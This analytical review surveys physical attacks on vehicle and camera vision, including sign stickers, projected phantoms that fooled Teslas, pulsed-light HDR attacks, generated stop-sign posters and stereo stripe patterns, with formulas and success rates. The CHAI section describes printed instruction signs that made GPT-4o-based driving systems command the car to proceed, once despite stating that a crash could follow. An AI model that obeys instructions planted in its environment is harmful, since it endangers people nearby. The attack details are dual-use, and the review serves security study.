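For a given average success rate, the formula gives a hiding attack the highest chance of working when the rate is the same in every segment of the approach. Uneven rates lower that chance, and a rate of zero in any segment reduces it to zero.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used the formula to recalculate earlier hiding results. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows t, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). One success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, another from 87.1 to 45.1 and a third from 47.5 to 5.2. The recalculated success rate for hiding attacks designed on a different model from the target was about 13 per cent.

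The new measure can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one earlier paper, the hiding attack looked easier than the appearing attack by the usual measure, but it was much harder once the researchers allowed for memory. One refinement had seemed to raise an attack's success by more than 20 per cent but added only 1 per cent at system level.

### How far to trust the formulas

The formulas treat each opportunity as independent of the others, but real errors tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture in nearly the same light. In the extreme case, an attack might work throughout nine approaches in ten and fail throughout the tenth. Its success rate would then be 90 per cent both in each segment and for hiding the sign over the whole approach, where the formula gives 59 per cent. If errors tend to occur together, the true figure for the worked example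 is between 59 and 90 per cent for hiding, and between 90 and 99.999 per cent for appearing.

A bigger uncertainty is the rule for when a car stores a sign, which only the manufacturer knows. The approach in the example lasts 2.5 seconds, or 75 frames at 30 frames per second. Suppose that an attack fools 90 per cent of frames, each independently. The attack would then hide the sign in fewer than one approach in a thousand if one detection is enough to store it, but in about 94 per cent of approaches if the car needs three detections in a row. These figures are a rough calculation, not results from the study.

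SysHA also requires more than an attacker may need, because it covers the whole approach up to the sign. A car that detects a stop sign five metres away will display it, but can't stop in time at normal speed. The redesigned FTE pattern had no effect on YOLOv3 between 5 and 10 metres, so its SysHA would be zero, yet the simulated car ran the stop sign in every run at 48 km/h. For a stop sign, it makes more sense to count only the distance before the last point where the car could brake in time. The full distance is a fairer choice for a speed limit sign, because a late reading is still useful to the driver.

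The commercial tests took place at 8 km/h. At that speed, the car in the example would have about 22 opportunities to store the sign instead of five, and an attack with a 90 per cent chance of success at each would hide the sign in only 9 per cent of approaches. By the researchers' formula, the tests therefore made hiding a sign harder than it would be at normal road speed, and some of the 28 failed combinations might do better against a faster car.

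Memory also can't be the whole reason the stickers failed. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the only car that any sticker fooled was one of the three with it. If memory were the main protection, the car without it should have been the easiest to fool. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the stickers did not transfer to the cars' recognition models, so memory had few successful attacks to undo. Wang, Xie and colleagues say only that memory "might be" a major factor. Separating the two explanations would require each car's frame-by-frame detections, which the displays do not show.

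### Does a missed detection change the driving?

Whether a car displays a sign does not fully determine whether it stops. Recent closed-loop studies test whether the car stops, but nearly all of them use simulators.

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that starts to brake once it has detected a stop sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a SysAdv patch on the sign and no defence in the car, it missed stops more often as its speed rose. Even when the researchers weakened the patch by shifting its brightness 60 per cent of the way towards that of its surroundings, the car missed over half its stops at 40 km/h. This fits the idea that a faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign.

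Wu and colleagues also made the simulated car process fewer images per second, but for the undefended car this hardly changed the results, which depended mainly on speed. If frames were independent, processing fewer images should have given the car fewer chances to detect the sign and caused more misses. The result suggests that the patch works or fails on neighbouring frames together, as one would expect if its success depends on distance.

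Their outdoor test with a printed patch gives a less alarming result than the simulator. As the camera approached from 20 metres, the patch had no effect until 12 metres, because the camera could not capture enough of its detail. It then hid the sign in 78 per cent of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. At 40 km/h, a car travels from 20 to 12 metres in about 0.7 seconds. The simulator's rate of 20 frames per second would give it 14 frames in that time, well above what the three-frame rule requires. A car like the simulated one would probably have begun to brake before this patch started to work.

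Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied what happens after the recognition model makes a mistake. They ran OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can install in more than 300 vehicle models, in a simulator with automatic emergency braking and a simulated driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react. They altered the software's estimates of the distance to the car ahead and of the curve it should follow, using amounts taken from earlier patch studies instead of displaying patches.

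OpenPilot was highly vulnerable by itself, and even without an attack it sometimes braked hard only when it was very close to the car ahead. Emergency braking and alert drivers prevented many of the simulated accidents, but the braking system needed its own sensor, separate from the deceived camera, to be reliable. Errors that steered the car out of its lane remained hard to correct. The benefit of emergency braking does not carry over to stop signs, because it reacts to an obstacle ahead, and a car that has missed a stop sign at an empty junction has no obstacle to detect.

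Even large perception errors do not always change what a car does. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested false position data in cars that share lidar measurements. In one scenario, the attack moved a stopped vehicle out of the lane on the victim car's map, and the car braked late in four of ten cases. The attack does not involve cameras, so only the general pattern is relevant here.

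An attack's effect on driving is harder to predict in newer systems. Some use a single large model that turns camera images directly into a driving path, so there is no separate sign detector whose misses can be counted. *AD²* (2026) therefore judges attacks on these systems by traffic violations, including collisions and missed stop signs. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked models that also produce written reasoning about the scene, and found that the effect on safety varied with the model and the type of accident. Sometimes an attack moved an already unstable car from one dangerous path to another, making one kind of accident rarer and another more common, a change that a count of wrong outputs would not show.

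### What the formulas imply for light

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested no light-based attacks, so the following points are inferences from their formulas and from the experiments described earlier.

Hiding a sign with light would be difficult if the car stores the signs it reads, because the light has to work from the moment the sign becomes readable. A lamp or projector aimed at the sign can already be on when the car arrives. An attacker aiming a laser at the lens has to find the camera first, and any delay gives the car time to store the sign. Liu and colleagues' laser-activated patch works only at close range, which would be too late if the car had already stored the sign.

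Even an attack that succeeds in most frames is much less likely to hide a sign for a whole approach. Zimmer and colleagues' infrared lamp achieved per-frame success rates of 79.8 and 85.7 per cent against a detector. If a car had five independent opportunities to detect the stop sign, the lamp would hide it in at most 32 and 46 per cent of approaches. These figures would be higher if errors occurred together, and lower for a slow car, which would have more than five opportunities.

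Appearing attacks do much better than hiding attacks when there are repeated opportunities. At 50 km/h, Liu and colleagues reported success rates of 84 per cent for hiding and 52 per cent for appearing. With five opportunities, the formulas give 42 per cent for hiding and 97 per cent for appearing. These estimates are weak because that test was very short, and they don't show whether the car would brake.

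The attacker might not need to keep the light on, because a car that stores a sign after one to three seconds could continue to display a false one after the light is gone.

Misreading attacks fall between the two cases, and the formulas do not cover them. If a car keeps the first label it stores, the early frames matter most, and Guo and colleagues' flickering lamp was much less reliable at that distance than at close range. If the car updates its memory when a later reading disagrees, the attack could still succeed because its effect is stronger at close range. The memory test does not show which of these a real car does, because the researchers hid the sign rather than replacing it with a different one.

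## What have light-based attacks done to products on sale?

A projected image has made a Tesla brake for a person who was not there, and a stop sign shown for half a second on a television screen has made a Tesla stop in the middle of a road. Both are appearing attacks, which only need to succeed briefly against a car that remembers signs. Light has also spoiled images from phones, security cameras and driver-assistance cameras, but there is less evidence of how those products responded. Light did not make a commercial car misread a real sign in any of these tests.

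### Projected people, signs and lanes

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) defines a "phantom" as a picture without depth that a driver-assistance system detects as a real object. The attacker projects an ordinary picture of a person, car or sign, or shows it on a screen. The attacker does not need to optimise a pattern or know anything about the model, because the model only has to recognise something that looks like a person or a sign. The researchers argue that nobody trained these models to tell real objects from pictures of them.

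Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) first targeted the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera with a small display that warns the driver but cannot brake or steer. In *MobilBye*, they projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device read signs at least 16 cm across, from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. It accepted signs in the wrong colours, even black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried. It could read a sign shown for just 100 milliseconds.

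In the paper's tests, the device ignored 15 of the 21 unusual speed limits, including 43 and 200, though it read 69 as 60 and 88 as 80. These results mostly contradict the paper's claim that the device reads nonexistent limits as similar real ones instead of ignoring them.

To test the effect of daylight, the team made 20 drives in each hour of the day. The attack worked on some drives in every hour, but it worked best in the evening and at night. The team gives no lux values. They also projected onto a white screen 2.5 metres from the projector, which is a much easier surface than the red paint of a stop sign. The same group has since written that sunlight would drown out a phantom projected by day.

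In a final demonstration, a drone carried the projector above a city street with a 30 km/h speed limit, and the device in a passing car displayed a limit of 90 km/h. The false reading would have affected the car's speed only if the driver had believed it.

On a closed road, a Tesla Model X travelling at 29 km/h with cruise control on detected a projected pedestrian and slowed to 23 km/h. Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020) describes the braking as sudden, though a drop of 6 km/h is modest. It also reports that projected lane markings made the car steer towards a lane of oncoming traffic. The car had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but they could not have confirmed the projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen to risk a false alarm rather than miss a real person.

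### A stop sign in an advertisement

People have time to notice a phantom that stays on the road for several seconds, so the team looked for the shortest display that works. They projected stop signs for different lengths of time onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises a WIRED article on the research, reports that the Tesla needed 0.42 seconds and the Mobileye device 0.125 seconds. The Tesla recognised every sign shown for longer than 0.42 seconds, but the team tested each of these longer durations no more than about 15 times.

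These are rough measurements of the time t in the formulas of Wang, Xie and colleagues. Outsiders otherwise have to guess t. The measurements come from older products and a very easy viewing position, but they are close to the half second and tenth of a second used in the earlier examples.

In the best-known demonstration, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) put a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played a fast-food advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in the upper left corner for 500 milliseconds. A Tesla approaching on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detected the sign and stopped. According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, the researchers also wrote an algorithm that finds the parts of a video where people are least likely to notice a sign.

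The attack made a Tesla that people could buy stop, a system-level success that few physical adversarial attacks have achieved. But the television stood in the car's path, whereas a real billboard stands beside or above the road. The short demonstration paper describes no run past the same screen without the stop sign, so the television itself may have contributed to the stop. The project's web page gives the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds, but the demonstration paper's figure of 500 milliseconds fits better with the time the Tesla needed in the projector test.

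The team reported the findings to Tesla and Mobileye in a series of emails. Tesla replied that it would not comment, according to Vumetric, and the team was still waiting to hear from Mobileye, according to the 2019 paper. The attacks worked on two generations of Tesla hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3, but evidence on newer cars is missing. The group later used a 2023 Tesla in a different study, but only its camera. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes projecting false lane lines in front of experimental vehicles on a track, not cars on sale.

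### Flashing emergency lights

A different study concerned police cars, ambulances and fire engines. Teslas on Autopilot had collided with 16 stationary emergency vehicles between 2018 and 2021, and researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the technology company Fujitsu suspected that the vehicles' flashing lights had played a part. Hope (2024), in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*, reported on a first version of their work, in which they called the effect EpileptiCar. The longer version, by Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, adds a Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer to the original five dashcams.

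The researchers recorded a car with emergency lights on its roof, first with the lights off and then with them on, and ran the recordings through four open-source detectors. In the Tesla's recording, the detectors identified the car with more than 90 per cent confidence when the lights were off. With the lights on, the confidence of three detectors repeatedly dropped below 40 per cent. In one pair of frames, confidence fell from 98 per cent to 3 per cent.

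The cause is lens flare, which spreads red and blue light over the picture and changes the colours of the car. The researchers checked this by measuring the lights with a light sensor. The lights pulsed about 1.3 times per second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. Three common tracking programs did not make up for the lost detections.

The size of the effect varied a lot with the colour of the lights and how dark it was. With blue lights, one detector was still at least 90 per cent confident in 90 per cent of frames, while with red and blue lights its confidence was below 40 per cent in a fifth of them. In a separate test with a phone five metres from the car, the same detector's lowest confidence was 95 per cent in bright daylight and 59 per cent in complete darkness. With a detection threshold of 50 per cent, it would not have missed the car in that test.

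The study used the seven driver-assistance products only as cameras, and nobody outside the companies knows whether their own software would have made the same errors. Feldman and colleagues say so in a disclaimer. In *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, Ben-Gurion University's copy of a WIRED report on the study's first version, Ben Nassi says he does not claim to know why the Teslas crashed, or even whether the weakness still exists. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated the crashes for three years and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

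NHTSA's reply to the researchers gives their theory some support. The regulator wrote that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in certain circumstances. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, but said it appreciated hearing about the work. None of the five dashcam makers replied to WIRED.

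An attacker could buy similar flashing emergency lights online and put them on or near a vehicle to hide it from approaching cars. The attacker would not need to aim them or know anything about the cars' detection model. But the lights are designed to attract attention, so the attack would work only if the approaching driver had stopped watching the road.

### How pulses of light upset HDR fusion

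*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) presents FLASH, an attack that degrades the picture while the camera is still putting it together. FLASH targets cameras that take the short and long exposures for HDR fusion one after another. Merging them assumes that the light stays the same throughout.

One commercial sensor uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a lamp gives regular, very brief pulses, the shortest exposure may record none of them while the longest records several. The exposures then give inconsistent readings of the scene's brightness. A steady lamp of the same average strength would brighten all three consistently.

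In one common method of fusion, the camera divides each recorded value by its exposure time and takes a weighted average:

estimated brightness = Σ wⱼ · (Iⱼ ÷ Tⱼ) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here Iⱼ is a pixel's value in exposure j, Tⱼ is the length of that exposure and wⱼ is its weight. If the pulses add brightness F to exposure k alone, the estimate rises by F · wₖ ÷ Σ wⱼ. For example, if a surface has a brightness of 10, the three exposures have equal weight and the pulses add 60 to the longest, the estimate becomes 10 + 60 ÷ 3 = 30, three times the true value. The camera may then compress the picture as if the whole scene were bright, which can leave the result too dark.

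The pulses can also darken the picture in a simpler way. If they turn the long exposure completely white, the camera may discard it. At night the remaining short exposures contain very little light, so the merged picture comes out dark even though a lamp is shining at the lens.

The attacker does not have to know the exposure times or synchronize the pulses with the start of each frame, but the pulses must fall unevenly across the exposures. Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to work on newer sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment.

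### What FLASH did to eight cameras

The team tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with a 2-watt lamp pointing straight at the camera from two metres away. Each camera filmed the scene with no lamp, with steady light, with flashes at random intervals and with the FLASH pulses. The steady light matched the measured strength of the pulsed light at the camera. This is a good design because it can separate the effect of the timing from that of a bright lamp.

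They call a frame severely darkened if it is at least 50 per cent darker than the matching comparison frame, and extremely darkened if it is at least 80 per cent darker. The table shows the share of extremely darkened frames.

| Camera | Against steady light | Against random flashes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Some frames go dark |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
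| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Some frames go dark |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than under steady light |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

On the iPhone, half the frames were extremely dark, but the median change in brightness was an increase of 214 per cent. The video must therefore have jumped between very dark and very bright frames, which would be hard to watch and perhaps hard for a recognition model to use. The team did not run a recognition model on the recordings, so the percentages don't measure how many objects a model would miss.

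The Wyze result is less dramatic than it sounds because it compares FLASH with steady light rather than with no lamp. Domeke and colleagues give the median brightness of the Wyze picture as 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under random flashes and 9.0 under FLASH. The unlit scene was already 84 per cent darker than the scene under steady light, and would itself count as extremely darkened. FLASH made the picture only about a fifth darker than it was with no lamp. A lamp shining into a camera ought to brighten the picture, so the result is good evidence that the timing of the pulses matters, but it does not show that FLASH can black out a clear picture.

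The Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared light in all ten FLASH trials, but in none of the ten trials with steady light or the ten with random flashes. This is a system-level effect on a product, though the team do not say how often the camera did the same in the unlit room, where it might have needed extra light anyway. Domeke and colleagues suggest that built-in lights could weaken the attack, so the reaction may help the camera.

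In both comparisons, at least 27 per cent of the frames from the camera without HDR were severely darkened, so pulsed light can disturb a picture without HDR fusion. The researchers accept this but point out that extreme darkening was much more common on the iPhone and the Wyze. That supports their HDR explanation, but they could not look inside either product to confirm it.

### Distance, daylight and the driver-assistance test

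In the team's simulations, which used a stronger, 12-watt lamp, the effect fell sharply beyond about ten metres and weakened when the lamp pointed to one side of the camera. By day, the change in brightness stayed below about 8 per cent even at the closest distance. At night, at four metres, it rose from 15 per cent with a 2-watt lamp to 80 per cent with a 20-watt lamp.

Tests with the real iPhone suggest that the attack needs near darkness. Compared with no lamp, FLASH raised the median brightness by 60 units in complete darkness, but lowered it by only 6 units at 27 lux, which a dimly lit room can reach, and by 4.5 at 239 lux. The median may hide larger changes if some frames brightened and others darkened, but these results give no sign that the attack would work on a well-lit street or in daylight.

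The eighth camera was the comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that owners fit to their cars. It runs OpenPilot, the software that Chen and colleagues studied in a simulator. The car stood still outdoors, with the 2-watt lamp three metres in front of the camera and pointing straight at it. The team filmed a speed limit sign, a traffic cone, a pedestrian and the open road.

The cone was affected most. The area around it was severely darkened in 23 of 100 frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with the background fell by 90.8 per cent. But in the median frame the cone was more than three times as bright as without the lamp. The areas around the sign and the pedestrian were never severely darkened, and neither was the picture as a whole. The main problem in those scenes was glare from the lamp.

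FLASH also changed OpenPilot's display, which normally showed a green path on an open road and a red one when an object blocked the way. During the attack it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that detection, planning or control failed. A missing path on a parked car's display could mean that the software could no longer detect the road, or that it had detected a bad picture and stopped offering a path.

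This test also lacks the steady-light comparison that made the indoor tests convincing. The lamp was either off or pulsing, so the results do not show whether HDR fusion failed or the lamp caused ordinary glare. Some frames contained a dark horizontal band, which a rolling shutter can produce under pulsed light even without HDR fusion. An attacker three metres from the camera would also be in plain view, only a step or two beyond the bonnet of many cars.

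The paper's ethics statement mentions no contact with the manufacturers. The work is also only weeks old, so it would be early to expect a retest.

### Filling a network with video

Goldberg, Brodt and colleagues (2025), in *LED there be DoS*, pointed a flickering laser at a network security camera to make it send more data. The attack targets the network rather than a recognition system, so it is not an adversarial attack in the sense used so far.

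Security cameras send less data by transmitting a complete picture only now and then, and in between transmitting just the parts that have changed. The Sunba camera in the test normally sent one complete picture of about 75 kilobytes in every 120 frames and about 5 kilobytes for each of the others, an average of 5.6 kilobytes per frame. Under the flickering laser, each frame differed so much from the last that it took about 30 kilobytes. The camera's traffic rose about sixfold, from 2.25 to 13.5 megabits per second.

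The researchers sent the extra 11 megabits per second through a link that could carry 100 and was already carrying 83 to 90. The network then lost 10 to 20 per cent of data packets in the best cases and up to 80 per cent in the worst. Some replies took three seconds instead of less than 30 milliseconds, and file transfers slowed by up to 90 per cent. Wireless networks had similar losses.

The attack works only if the network is nearly full, carries the cameras' video alongside important traffic and has no limit on how much the cameras may send. On a link of 1,000 megabits per second, the same camera would add about 1 per cent. An attacker who could reach many cameras at once would do more damage, but the team tested only one. The laser must also stay on the lens from a suitable angle. It often replaced most of the picture with glare, which a guard watching the screen would notice.

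### Blinding the camera

An attacker who only wants to ruin a picture can use an older, simpler method called blinding, which means shining a strong steady light into the lens until the picture turns white. According to Domeke and colleagues' own comparison of attack types, blinding needs no access to the camera, no measurements of it, no knowledge of the recognition model and no exact timing. FLASH shares these advantages but needs a suitable pulse rate and a camera that takes its exposures in sequence.

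However, FLASH may need less light than blinding a camera does. In the Wyze test, the steady lamp was far too weak to blind the camera and made a nearly black scene easier to see, while pulses of the same measured strength left the picture dark. A dark picture might also pass for a dark night or a faulty camera, although nobody has tested whether a guard or an alarm would be slower to notice it.

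Blinding a security camera with light may help a burglar as much as blacking out its picture. But blinding is easy to detect, as the simple alarm in Köhler and colleagues' study showed. A strong laser can also permanently destroy a camera's sensor, according to earlier research that Nassi and colleagues cite, and the damage would leave evidence. An attacker who blinds a car's camera can't control what happens next, since the car might brake, hand control to the driver or carry on using its other sensors.

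### Which effects have reached products?

| Effect | Furthest result on a product | Shown only on research models or systems |
|---|---|---|
| False object | A Tesla slowed for a projected person and stopped for a sign on a screen; a Mobileye device displayed a false speed limit | False signs made with lens flare or a laser-activated patch |
| Real sign missed or misread | Google's image recognition service missed a stop sign under projected light | All such tests with a moving car |
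| Degraded picture | Dark frames from an iPhone and a Wyze camera; OpenPilot stopped displaying a path in a parked car | Cars missed because of flashing emergency lights |

False objects have had the most success against products on sale, probably because they do not depend on a flaw in one particular model. Any system that recognises stop signs may recognise a good picture of one. Degrading the camera's image does not depend on such a flaw either, but the attacker cannot predict how the product will respond.

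To make a car miss or misread a real sign, an attacker usually needs a pattern designed for the car's recognition model. The sticker tests with commercial cars suggest that such patterns often fail when the model is unknown. Light-based attacks might fail as often, but the studies of projectors, infrared lamps and flickering LEDs on signs used research models or an online service, so their effect on commercial cars is untested.

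## How do light-based attacks compare with printed patches?

Printed patches have a better record than light-based attacks in daylight and throughout a vehicle's approach to a sign. Light gives the attacker more control over when the attack happens and which vehicle it affects. The published success rates do not show which method is more dangerous, because the studies measured different outcomes under different conditions.

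### How attackers design a patch

A computer that searches freely for a pattern will pick the colours that most disturb the model, and a printer cannot produce many of them. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) dealt with this in *Accessorize to a Crime*, which used printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition. They printed a chart of colours, photographed it to see how each one came out, and gave the search a penalty called the non-printability score:

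NPS = Σ ∏ |p − c|

Here p is a colour in the pattern and c is a colour that the printer can produce. For each p, the product runs over all the printable colours, so it is zero if p matches any of them and large if p is far from all of them. The sum adds these products over the whole pattern.

Eykholt and colleagues built this penalty into the search for their stop-sign stickers. Slightly simplified, they solved

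minimise, over δ: λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(x + T(M · δ)), y*)]

where δ is the change in colour and M a mask that confines it to the stickers. The letter x stands for a picture of the sign, and T bends and shrinks the stickers to match the sign's position in that picture. J is small when the model f gives the wrong label y*, and E averages over many real and simulated views. To place the stickers, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few points. They then put stickers where the remaining changes clustered and ran the search again for the colours.

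Colour limits are easier to handle for print than for light. An attacker can measure a printer's colours once, at home, but the colours a projector can produce on a sign change from hour to hour with the daylight falling on the sign.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed the need to touch the object. They averaged over many background pictures and over the patch's position, size and angle, so the patch did not depend on any one scene. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier was 97 per cent confident that a photograph of a banana on a table showed a banana. When the printed patch lay beside the banana, the classifier was 99 per cent confident that the photograph showed a toaster.

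A very striking pattern can drown out everything else in a classifier's picture, but a detector would normally still have found the banana.

### Larger and more realistic tests

Most patch studies test a few patterns in one or two places. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains more than 1,000 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, taken at many distances and angles and in varied light. The researchers designed the patches to make three common detectors report objects that were not there. The patches sometimes made detectors report the intended object, even detectors they were not designed for, but the researchers found it very hard to keep an attack working in such uncontrolled settings.

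*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) tests patches digitally on street photographs containing more than 14,000 real traffic signs, adjusting each patch to match the sign's angle to the camera and the lighting. It concludes that patches may be less of a threat than earlier work suggested, and that success in simpler simulations does not predict success under these more realistic conditions. Both studies predate the generated signs described below, so their findings apply mainly to patterns built up point by point.

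Tests on products show that an attacker sometimes needs few materials. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, Tencent's Keen Security Lab (2019) put three small stickers on the road surface, and a Tesla Model S took them for a lane marking and steered towards the lane for oncoming traffic. The team had broken into the car's computer and studied its software, so it knew far more about the car than a stranger would. Tesla replied that a driver can take over at any time.

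In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*, Povolny and Trivedi (2020) of the security company McAfee used only a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate before the tester braked. A newer Mobileye camera did not misread the altered sign. Mobileye objected that a person could misread the sign too, which is reasonable, although a driver would find an 85 mph limit odd on an ordinary road.

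Optimised stickers have done worse on recent cars. When UC Irvine researchers tested four commercially available cars, the overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. The university's announcement warned that cheap attacks can make signs undetectable to some vehicles, which was true of one of the four (UC Irvine, 2025).

### Generated signs

The newest printed attacks on signs do much better, mainly because they no longer rely on a fine pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, an appearing attack that uses a text-to-image model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a written description remains. The attacker might ask for a stop sign with a ghost painted on it instead of the word "STOP". A computer tests each picture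 on a detector, adjusts the starting noise and the guidance, and generates another.

The search makes a sum of two terms as small as possible:

L = L_s + λ · L_d

L_d is the average of max(0, threshold − score)² over the detector's boxes that best match the poster's position, where score is a box's score for "stop sign" and threshold is the detection threshold. A box contributes nothing once its score passes the threshold. L_s uses the recognition model CLIP to measure how far the picture is from the description of the disguise. Without L_s the attack worked slightly better, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", which would reveal the attack to people.

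Ma and colleagues printed the results as 60 cm posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. The detector registered the intended sign in 83.3 per cent of frames overall. The table gives the rates under different lighting.

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

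The stop-sign poster worked best in sunshine and worst at night, whereas the SLAP projector attack needed dim light and was reliable at 120 lux but mostly failed at 600 lux.

The posters also transferred well to other detectors. A stop-sign poster designed using the detector YOLOv5 worked on six others in 64 to 100 per cent of frames on a sunny day. In a separate digital test, an older pattern by Zhao and colleagues, meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, fooled the detector it was designed for in 98.6 per cent of cases but seven others in only 0.5 to 20.4 per cent.

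Ma and colleagues say the reason for the good transfer is poorly understood, but one of their experiments suggests an answer. When they removed the text from the description of a stop sign, people recognised the result only 19 per cent of the time, while the detector still recognised it 82 per cent of the time. Removing the shape or the colour lowered the detector's rate to 62 or 69 per cent. Detectors seem to depend more on the red octagon than people do, and less on the word. Any detector trained on stop signs has learned the octagon, so a poster that keeps that shape does not have to exploit a quirk of one model.

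The team then tested two commercially available cars. On a sunny afternoon, they drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. After each pass, they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, so they used a 5 km/h limit and a "children crossing" sign. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 per cent of passes. They do not state the total number of passes, but one failure in 30 or 40 would fit that figure.

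This is some of the strongest evidence for any physical adversarial attack on commercial cars, though it concerns the cars' displays, not their braking. In a simulator, a car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs.

DiffSign's disguise is weaker than its attack. Of 121 people who judged the pictures, 21 per cent thought they contained a real sign, and only 41 per cent thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. DiffSign is also more like the projected "phantoms" of Nassi and colleagues than like Eykholt's stickers, because DiffSign and the phantoms both show the car something that resembles a sign.

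### Written instructions and striped patterns

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacks driving systems that use a vision-language model to decide what to do. The attacker holds up a sign with an instruction, and its wording and colours affect whether the attack works. In one example, a sign saying "Proceed" failed to move a car that had stopped for pedestrians, but succeeded after its colours were changed. To find an effective sign, the attacker tests many combinations of words and colours on a set of pictures, keeps the best ones and tries similar combinations. This requires the model's answers and the instructions the system gives it, but not the model's parameters.

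The headline rate for driving, 81.8 per cent, comes from recorded street photographs with the sign inserted digitally. The target was DriveLM, a research system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rate was 54.7 per cent with the open model InternVL, and neither test involved a moving car.

For the physical test, the team put a small robot vehicle in front of another as an obstacle and printed the sign on paper. GPT-4o's output was a command to proceed in 87.8 per cent of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3 per cent with no sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3, 42.1 and 17.4 per cent respectively. These figures appear to count commands given for single photographs, not collisions. One GPT-4o answer stated that moving forward could cause a crash but still followed the sign's instruction.

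Burbano and colleagues also used printed words to make a simulated drone land on a cluttered roof in 92 per cent of runs. They tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. The attack does not require print. A projector could put the same words on a wall, and the researchers suggest a removable display.

Striped patterns disturb a different step, the measurement of distance. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and finds the same point in both pictures. The nearer the point, the further it shifts between them:

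Z = f · B ÷ d

Z is the distance to the point, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. If a surface carries identical stripes every p metres, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour. For a flat surface facing the cameras, it follows that

false distance = Z · B ÷ (B + n · p)

where n is the number of stripes by which the match is wrong. With cameras 30 cm apart and a stripe every 10 cm, a car 10 metres away could seem to be at 7.5 metres (n = 1) or 15 metres (n = −1). These are calculated examples, and they show only that wrong matches are available. The right match (n = 0) is still there, and the system may use the surroundings to pick it.

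Simple repetition may achieve little. In a test reported in *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a plain repeating pattern appeared at 7.1 metres instead of 7, and the paper argues for a more elaborate structure. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested designed patches in the physical world. A ground vehicle with cameras at the height of an SUV's drove to within two metres of them and recorded about 144 pairs of pictures per test. The vehicle had no lidar, so the researchers compared the results with another camera-based estimate instead of a measured distance. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an entire vehicle with a pattern so that the vehicle blends into the background of the depth picture.

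*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that repeated patterns caused depth errors across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and that a small, well-placed pattern was enough. In the driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a full-size car, which made part of the car seem close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

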